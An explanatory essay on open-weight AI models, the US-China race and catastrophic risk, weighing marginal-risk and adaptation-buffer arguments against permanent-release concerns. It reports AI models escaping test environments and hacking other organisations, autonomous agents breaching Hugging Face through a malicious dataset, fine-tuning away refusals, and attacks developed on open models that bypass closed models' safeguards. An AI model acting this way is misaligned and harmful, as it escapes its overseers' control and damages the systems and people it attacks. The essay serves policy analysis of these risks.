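# Open-weight AI models, the US-China race and catastrophic risk

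## Open and closed models, and who releases them

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. As of December 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The strongest models overall are closed and come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The open models trail them by some months.

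People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about how much this lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it, matters. Some hold that a model well behind the frontier (the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date) adds little danger to what already exists. Others reply that the lag only delays the danger. And some think that what matters is whether the United States or China leads, which raises the question of whether the two countries are racing towards the same thing.

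News reports often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Strictly, an open-source release would include the training data and code as well as the weights, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), notes that few developers release all three. The weights are what matter for risk, because they are all a user needs to run and modify the model.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

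A company that runs its model as a service can log requests, notice that someone seems to be planning a break-in or growing a pathogen, and close the account. If a flaw turns up, the company can change the model for every user overnight or, if the flaw is bad enough, withdraw the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor, correct or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. A corrected version protects only those who choose to download it, and deleting the original page leaves the files on other people's disks. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The developer may still run its own service, as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do, and may monitor use there, but users who don't want to be monitored can run the same model elsewhere.

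A dispute over distillation shows both the usefulness and the limits of monitoring. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) recounts the accusation and stresses that it remains contested; Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into its latest model. Anthropic could count the exchanges because Claude ran on its own servers, but by its own account some 16 million had gone through.

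How much a follower can copy this way is uncertain. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, points out that even a close copy is likely to depart from its teacher's behaviour at some point in a long task. If it departs with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or 63% for a thousand steps at a rate of one in a thousand. The copy was trained only on situations its teacher encountered, so it has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. Developers also hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the best material to learn from. These points seem right for pure imitation, but they apply less to a laboratory that distils first and then lets its model practise on real tasks, where it can learn to recover from its own errors. Taboga treats the matter as open.

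Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home. The files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and running the model takes a cluster of server chips. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B at about 52 gibibytes, or 29 in a compressed version. One good chip can hold it. Most people who want the largest open models will therefore rent them from a hosting company, and that company, rather than the developer, will decide whether to watch for misuse.

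### Three routes to catastrophe

The debate has three kinds of disaster in mind, and open weights bear on each of them differently.

Misuse is the clearest case, in which someone uses a model to attack computer networks that many people depend on, or to make a biological or chemical weapon. The loss of monitoring matters directly because the attacker can work on a private copy with the refusals removed.

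Loss of control means that AI systems act towards goals nobody intended and people can't correct or stop them. A developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a closed model can guard against this by switching the model off. It can't do the same for copies of an open model, which their owners can keep running wherever they want and with whatever instructions they choose.

In the third route, two governments that each fear falling behind may skimp on safety, or one may resort to sabotage or force before the other gains a decisive advantage. Open weights affect this risk less directly, by sharing one side's progress with the other and with everyone else, which could ease the race or speed it up.

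Arguments about a race usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary widely. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has used a far more demanding one, under which AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the same commission, Luong (2026) warns that the usual Chinese term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" but in Chinese documents refers to broadly capable AI, without equating it with human intelligence. A Chinese plan for "general AI" may therefore be a plan to improve factories.

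### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Until late 2024 the best-known open-weight models were American. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published its Llama family, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its licence let anyone reuse it, and DeepSeek reported scores about level with those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. The price shocked people more than the scores did. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

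Other Chinese developers followed quickly. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-4.5 at the end of July. Even the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had loudly defended closed models, published weights in June.

OpenAI responded in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models small enough to run on modest hardware, but kept its flagship closed. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 open releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena by 4 December 2025. Chatbot Arena bases its rankings on users' votes between pairs of answers. Developers can game such rankings, and small differences mean little, but 22 places is a large gap.

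Kimi K3 was the next most important release. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). It has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), about four times as many as R1. Taboga records that it ranked third at release on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The price advantage was smaller this time. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens per answer that running the whole index on it cost only 29% less. The largest share-price falls that Taboga records after the launch were at rival Chinese laboratories, with Zhipu's shares losing 35% in three days.

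Chinese publishers of open models include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi, and Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen in all. American firms have mostly kept their best models closed and published smaller or more specialised ones. Google publishes the Gemma family, including Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Nvidia publishes Nemotron, sometimes with its training data. The American start-up Reflection joined them in 2026, according to PYMNTS' *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters. An Amazon vice president said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that no American company of Amazon's standing was offering such a model and that Amazon meant to fill the gap.

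### Why Chinese firms give their weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and a firm that publishes the weights lets its competitors sell access to the model. Chinese firms still have several commercial reasons to publish weights, which vary by firm.

The most obvious reason for releasing weights is reach. Free weights attract developers abroad who would never have signed a contract with an unknown company in Beijing, and some of them later become paying customers. Alibaba can sell them cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models drive demand for training and for inference (running a trained model). Moonshot has no comparable cloud business. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2025 that publishing does little to improve the base model but helps to find customers, such as a start-up that wants to train a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2. *Why Is China Giving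 Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a March 2024 interview in which Yang said more bluntly that a firm with the leading model would be irrational to open it, and that "It's the laggards who might do that instead."

That remark deserves some weight because the man who made it was then running a closed laboratory and later changed course. It suggests that companies tend to release their models openly when they are behind, and that a Chinese firm that took the lead might stop doing so. Beijing might also restrict releases. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba and others whether foreigners should be able to download weights at all.

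Trust is a second motive. A foreign bank may not want to send its data to servers subject to Chinese intelligence law, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Researchers also care about their standing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open source as more of a cultural habit than a commercial one, and said that "contributing to it earns us respect".

Publishing a model also costs less when training is cheap. DeepSeek put the computing bill for R1's base model at $5.6 million and for the final reinforcement-learning stage (training by trial and reward) at $294,000. Outside estimates for other large models of the period ran from $79 million to $192 million. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and later analysts have doubted them. Chinese laboratories also build on each other's releases, so each release lowers the next firm's costs.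 But this explanation is weakening as training costs rise. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. The revenue a firm gives up matters as much as what it spends, and Luong points out that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

Analysts disagree about how far chip shortages explain China's open releases. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and one explanation is that a laboratory without enough chips to serve its users publishes the weights so that others can run the model for them. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this because Alibaba, which has the largest stock of AI chips in China, is also the most prolific publisher. Yet Taboga notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Alibaba's case shows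 that a firm can have good reasons to publish without being short of chips, but a shortage may still matter to Moonshot, which lacks Alibaba's other reasons. It is largely undisputed that the controls also pushed Chinese engineers towards designs that use only a fraction of the model for each token, and so need less computation on whatever hardware the user has.

### How widely people use them

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, found that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. In the latest week on record at 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of tokens and American ones for 19%, according to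 Five Badgers tracker figures that CNBC reported and UA.News repeated in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

How Chinese and American models compare in usage depends on the unit of measurement. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that Chinese models accounted for 86.7 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026 and American models for 19 trillion, a ratio of more than four to one. For the same week, The Dong-A Ilbo reported in *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) that Chinese models received 48% of requests, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. A comparison by spending would differ again. Paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between January and November 2026 while spending grew 7.6-fold, so a large share of tokens need not mean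 a large share of revenue.

OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* cautions that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the big cloud providers, and none of this traffic passes through OpenRouter. It also excludes the chatbots that ordinary people use. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* put the American share of visits to the major chatbot sites at about 93% in August 2025, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the American share of app downloads at 81% in the third quarter of 2026. The 73% is best read as a measure of what price-conscious developers choose when switching is easy. It also counts models by nationality, without separating open from closed.

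The gap in the data that matters most for risk is that nobody can count the copies people run on their own machines. Download totals help a little. Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. But one download can serve a million users or none, and a model can be re-released under another name. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0, which was partly funded by a government programme for national AI, on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders learned this from the model's configuration files when it launched in March 2026.

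## The case that weaker open models add little risk

People who defend open releases mostly accept that nobody can count or recall the copies. They argue that a model well behind the frontier adds little marginal risk, meaning it gives attackers little they couldn't already get from other models and tools. They also argue that the months in which only closed models have a dangerous ability give everyone else time to prepare. This second argument can hold even if the first fails, because a release that adds real risk may still come after the defences are ready.

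### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard version of the first claim. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had a stake in open models. They complained that warnings about open models often described a danger without comparing it to a baseline. For example, the facts a model can recite about a pathogen may already be on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for judging any kind of misuse and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

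1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, layer their protections and pay outsiders to report flaws.
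4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no malicious users who had automated vulnerability detection with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool to cover more code.
6. State the assumptions. Here the authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

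They concluded that the marginal risk was low for this threat. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, meaning these six had not shown an added risk, though such a risk might still exist.

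Kapoor and colleagues did not assume that closed models are safe either. Security staff look for flaws as part of their job, so a company that monitors its model can't easily tell them from attackers. The framework covers misuse but not loss of control, because Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside as speculative. They also warned that it can't settle a release decision alone, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

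The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took the same approach a few months later. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models or ordinary technology such as search engines. Future open models also had to add to the risk from those already released, which nobody can withdraw.

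After reading 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks, including by tracking the lag between closed and open models, and prepare to act. NTIA conceded that evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models, and that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them. It also did not think that the existence of one unsafe model made it wise to distribute another.

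Both documents describe the models of 2024, when NTIA could say that no model, open or closed, helped with biological or chemical weapons more than the internet did. Official testing has improved since then. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The evidence on hacking has changed far more, as the 2026 events described below show. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, keeps the comparison with existing models but warns that a comparison on release day isn't enough to determine how much harm may follow. Users can later remove the protections by fine-tuning, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

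### The adaptation buffer

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how cheaper chips and better algorithms let developers get more performance each year from the same spending on training computation. More people can therefore afford any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they stay ahead and will usually be the first to encounter a new capability, including a dangerous one. They can then warn others and build defensive tools with models stronger than the attackers have.

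Pilz and colleagues saw limits to this. Leaders lose their advantage where performance hits a ceiling, and some fields may favour the attacker however large the defender's lead. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also pointed out that a developer who publishes weights spares everyone else the cost of training. The capability then spreads as soon as one rich company publishes, instead of staying with a few such companies until training becomes cheap.

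In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or engineer pathogens, but she rejects the plan of keeping such abilities out of their hands for good. A government concerned with the most advanced models can monitor a few enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to deny everyone a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it has to monitor more and more people as that ability gets cheaper, and eventually anyone with a gaming computer. Nuclear controls were burdensome even though they had the advantage, noted by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that nuclear weapons depend on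 enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner would use the buffer to help power and water operators improve their security, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and much of this work involves no AI. She would also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their spread, and she values the current lag of months or years between frontier models and their open equivalents. Her argument is therefore compatible with temporary limits on open releases. She does not extend it to AI systems that escape control, and she doubts that the buffer would protect us if several new threats arrived within a few years.

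### When the buffer is long enough

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model's dangerous capability L months after the closed model acquires it. If defenders start work as soon as the closed model has the capability and need D months to get their fixes in place, they are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is no greater than L. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so 4 to 7 is a reasonable range for L in that area.

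| Time defenders need | Open model at month 4 | Open model at month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | No exposure, 1 month to spare | No exposure, 4 months to spare |
| 6 months | 2 months of exposure | No exposure, 1 month to spare |
| 12 months | 8 months of exposure | 5 months of exposure |

If the work takes three months, either lag is long enough. If it takes six, the outcome depends on which lag is correct. If it takes a year, even the longer lag leaves five months of exposure.

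These figures make the defenders' position look better than it is in two ways. Each month of delay in starting takes a month off the buffer, so defenders who learn of the capability only at month 2 finish a six-month job at month 8 and miss both dates. The calculation also assumes that attackers have no access before month L, but someone who steals the closed model or gets around its refusals can attack sooner. Defenders also differ in how long they need. If a bank needs three months and a hospital twelve, an open release at month 7 comes after the bank has finished but leaves the hospital exposed until month 12.

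### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would keep its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and give it to defenders first. It thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

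The model quickly found flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged a bottleneck, because people have to check each finding and then write and test a patch. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, which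 would fit easily into a four-month buffer if the flaws came one at a time.

On the same day, Anthropic's public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted, listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 open-source projects, 97 of them patched. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth to maintainers. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Even on the higher figure, maintainers were patching only about a hundred a month, and at that rate they would need roughly another year and a half to fix the flaws already reported.

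The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that maintainers rated only 51% of findings as high or critical, while Anthropic's model had rated 92% of them that way. Companies fixing their own code also move faster. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on sale. But outsiders can't check much of this. Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

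Schneier, a security expert, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, an open model with the same skill adds less risk, because attackers could already find the flaws. There is some evidence for his view. The Decoder reported that the security company AISLE gave eight models, some of them small and open, the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. But AISLE had already chosen the code for them, and an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working attack. The research organisation Epoch AI judged that Mythos was a major advance at turning flaws into attacks, and put it about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. Open models may therefore take longer than usual to match it, which would give defenders more time.

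### What openness offers in return

Supporters of open release also claim that its benefits justify accepting some added risk. One example comes from Hugging Face, which autonomous AI agents broke into in July 2026. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that investigators then tried to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It finished the analysis in hours, when the work would usually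 have taken days.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI said the attacking agents ran on its models, so the defender was using an open model against closed ones. An earlier Fortune (2026) report said that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

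Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models can also relax those safeguards for people they have vetted, and in October 2026 Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access. That helps defenders who apply before an attack, but they must still send their data to another company. The episode also shows that a model behind the frontier can do serious security work, and some of the same skill would help an attacker.

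A second benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny. Anyone with the weights can study how a model works inside, test it for dangerous behaviour and repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights alone don't reveal the training data, and that open weights make scrutiny possible but don't guarantee it.

The third claimed benefit is less concentrated power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will do for everyone who uses it, while people who build on an open model can decide for themselves. If most services relied on a single model, one flaw could also affect them all. Open models do little, though, to reduce dependence on the few firms that supply the chips. In an article for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras argued that banning Chinese open models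 would entrench the large American companies. He would rather prosecute fraud and theft than ban a class of software. He cited a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. He is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the survey suggests that a ban would be costly.

### Whether defence keeps pace

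The argument from timing depends on defenders finishing their patching before the open model arrives, and this is its weakest premise. Kapoor and colleagues listed it among their assumptions, and Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, has had doubts about it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that people were overreacting to Mythos, but he was unsure how much of the most important software anyone could repair with a few months of private access. Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were patching, but he expected the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

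New capabilities also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. Much of defenders' work from Mythos was still unfinished when Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones would be, because nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had switched off some protections, and a configuration error gave the models a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

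The lag before open models catch up gives defenders lasting protection only if they can deal with new dangerous capabilities as fast as they appear. Suppose a new capability appears every four months, open models follow seven months behind, and the same team needs six months to deal with each. The team finishes the first job at month 6, a month before the open model arrives. It finishes the second at month 12, one month too late, the third three months too late and the fourth five months too late. A longer lag would delay the first failure, but after that the team would still fall another two months behind each time. To prevent that, defenders would need more people, or tools that cut the repair time to four months. Better models may well provide such tools, as the rapid patching by Anthropic's customers suggests, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software have not yet sped up nearly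 as much.

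## The case that a lag only postpones the danger

People who want limits on open releases usually accept that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones. They deny that this makes the releases safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some capabilities are dangerous once a model reaches a certain level, whatever other models can do.
2. Closed models will reach that level, if they haven't already.
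3. Open-weight models will reach the same level some months later.
4. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model.

If all four are true, the lag affects when everyone gets the dangerous capability but not whether they get it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes an early version of this argument. It refers to "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because the frontier keeps moving. Some models with dangerous abilities will therefore end up behind it, and the paper says developers should still be cautious about releasing them. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

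### Who denies which premise

Kapoor et al. and NTIA judge a release by the risk it adds (its marginal risk), so they would reject the claim that a level of capability is dangerous whatever else exists. Their objection is fair for the tenth open model to reach a given level, but it gives no reassurance about the first.

The strength of the claim also depends on the threat, and it is most convincing for biology, because a virus does the same thing to a human body however good the best AI models are. In hacking, the capability a model needs to be dangerous tends to rise, because an attack stops working on a system once its owners fix the flaw it relies on. An escaped AI system would have to deal with whatever stronger systems people could use against it.

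After what Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026, it is hard to deny that closed models can reach a dangerous level in hacking. Whether they can do so in biology is less settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* only that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

The claim that open models will catch up assumes that someone keeps publishing them. Chinese firms might stop if they took the lead or if Beijing intervened. American policy might also widen the gap. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation is how its developers can get within a few months of American ones.

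Critics generally accept that release is permanent. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American companies should publish more open models, but he grants that developers can't recall them.

Toner objects to an unlisted assumption that the capability will still be dangerous when the open model arrives. If society uses the adaptation buffer well, the danger may have passed by then. All four premises could therefore be true and the conclusion could still be false.

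### What permanence adds

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, that is a reason for caution, even if the model is probably harmless.

Testing before release also matters more when the release is permanent. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety standards, but only a closed model's release can be reversed. Testers of an open model have to find every danger before publication, including any that users could later create by modifying it. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted risk assessments to consider how someone might fine-tune a model for misuse.

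But waiting has drawbacks too, and they affect some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. When a developer withholds a model, people look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a foreign release. If a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so this is also the share of the capability that an open release would add for that group at that date.

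In his baseline, well-resourced attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. A release after one year would therefore add 39% of the capability for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding the model would have held the defenders back more. But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain nearly 100%.

These rates are assumptions, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. Commey draws no general conclusion for or against release, and finds that opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can each outweigh the benefit to defenders. His model still shows that a restriction does little to delay a state that can steal what it wants, but much more to delay a lone attacker or small group that can't.

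### How a weaker model can be more dangerous

Attackers care about how much help a model will actually give. A closed model may know more than an open one and still give less help, because its developer's safeguards and monitoring get in the way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that some AI systems with several layers of safeguards withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

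Users of an open model can remove such protections, train it to do things it couldn't do before, or connect it to other software. Seger and colleagues concluded that tests on the original model may not show how altered copies will behave.

They also pointed out that people usually have good reason to install a software update, because it protects them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability. Anyone who wanted that ability has a reason to keep the old version. An open release can weaken closed models too, since researchers had used two open models to develop attacks that also got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

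Computing costs give less protection than they seem to. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2. Anyone could then rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware, but an attacker may need only a few good answers and can rent a cluster for an afternoon.

### Many copies and no safety staff

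The same argument applies to loss of control. Large developers employ staff to watch for unintended behaviour, and even they miss some of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. With an open model, thousands of separate users would each have to notice the problem and switch off their own copies, and most have no safety staff.

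Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single person could cause a loss of control by letting loose a capable AI agent without safeguards. Small chances add up when many people run the same model. If ten thousand groups each have a one in ten thousand chance of letting such an agent loose in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

This version of the argument has less evidence than the one about misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had instructed to cause harm, and admit that it was harmless in practice. In their account, a stronger agent might win by using bioweapons and hacked humanoid robots. Seger and colleagues also described a model's ability to spread by itself as more speculative than the other dangers. The lag might help here too, if people with stronger closed models could contain an escaped open one. They would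 have to find the copies in time, and some would be running on private machines in countries that don't cooperate.

### A red line for biology

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They proposed that governments let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the restricted group, because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, along with attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A web browser gets frequent security updates, but the software that controls a water plant may go years or decades without one, because the plant can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business.

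Hendrycks and colleagues worried more about companies publishing model weights than about theft. They thought it implausible that companies could protect their weights against a superpower, and recommended security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders. It is bad if a rival government steals a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction, but if a company publishes one, terrorists get it too, and they are far more likely than a government to use it to make a bioweapon. The paper therefore suggests an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

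This threshold is absolute because it depends on what a model can do, not on how far it trails the frontier. Models may also be close to reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that, by early 2025, some models without biological safeguards scored above experts on many virology benchmarks. But a benchmark score doesn't prove that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, so any such agreement would need a better test.

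### How much a few months are worth

A critic could reply that this argument undervalues delay, and supporters of restriction largely agree. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution and that its purpose is to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which Toner also recommends. Seger and colleagues wrote that some models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but might become safe as society grew more resilient.

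Restricting models permanently would be difficult because training keeps getting cheaper. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and would have cost $450,000 by September 2022.

So both sides value delay but disagree about whether the existing lag provides enough of it. Suppose an openly available capability carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until defences are ready, and closed models add no risk. The 2% figure is invented, but it allows a comparison over the ten years after a closed model first reaches that capability.

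| When defences are ready | Open model available at once | Open model available after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 1.0% | 0% |
| After 3 years | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Not within ten years | 18.3% | 17.3% |

A seven-month lag removes all the risk if defences take six months to arrive, about a fifth of it if they take three years, and little of it if they never arrive. The claim that a lag only postpones the danger is therefore close to true for threats that are very slow to defend against, but false for threats that people can counter quickly.

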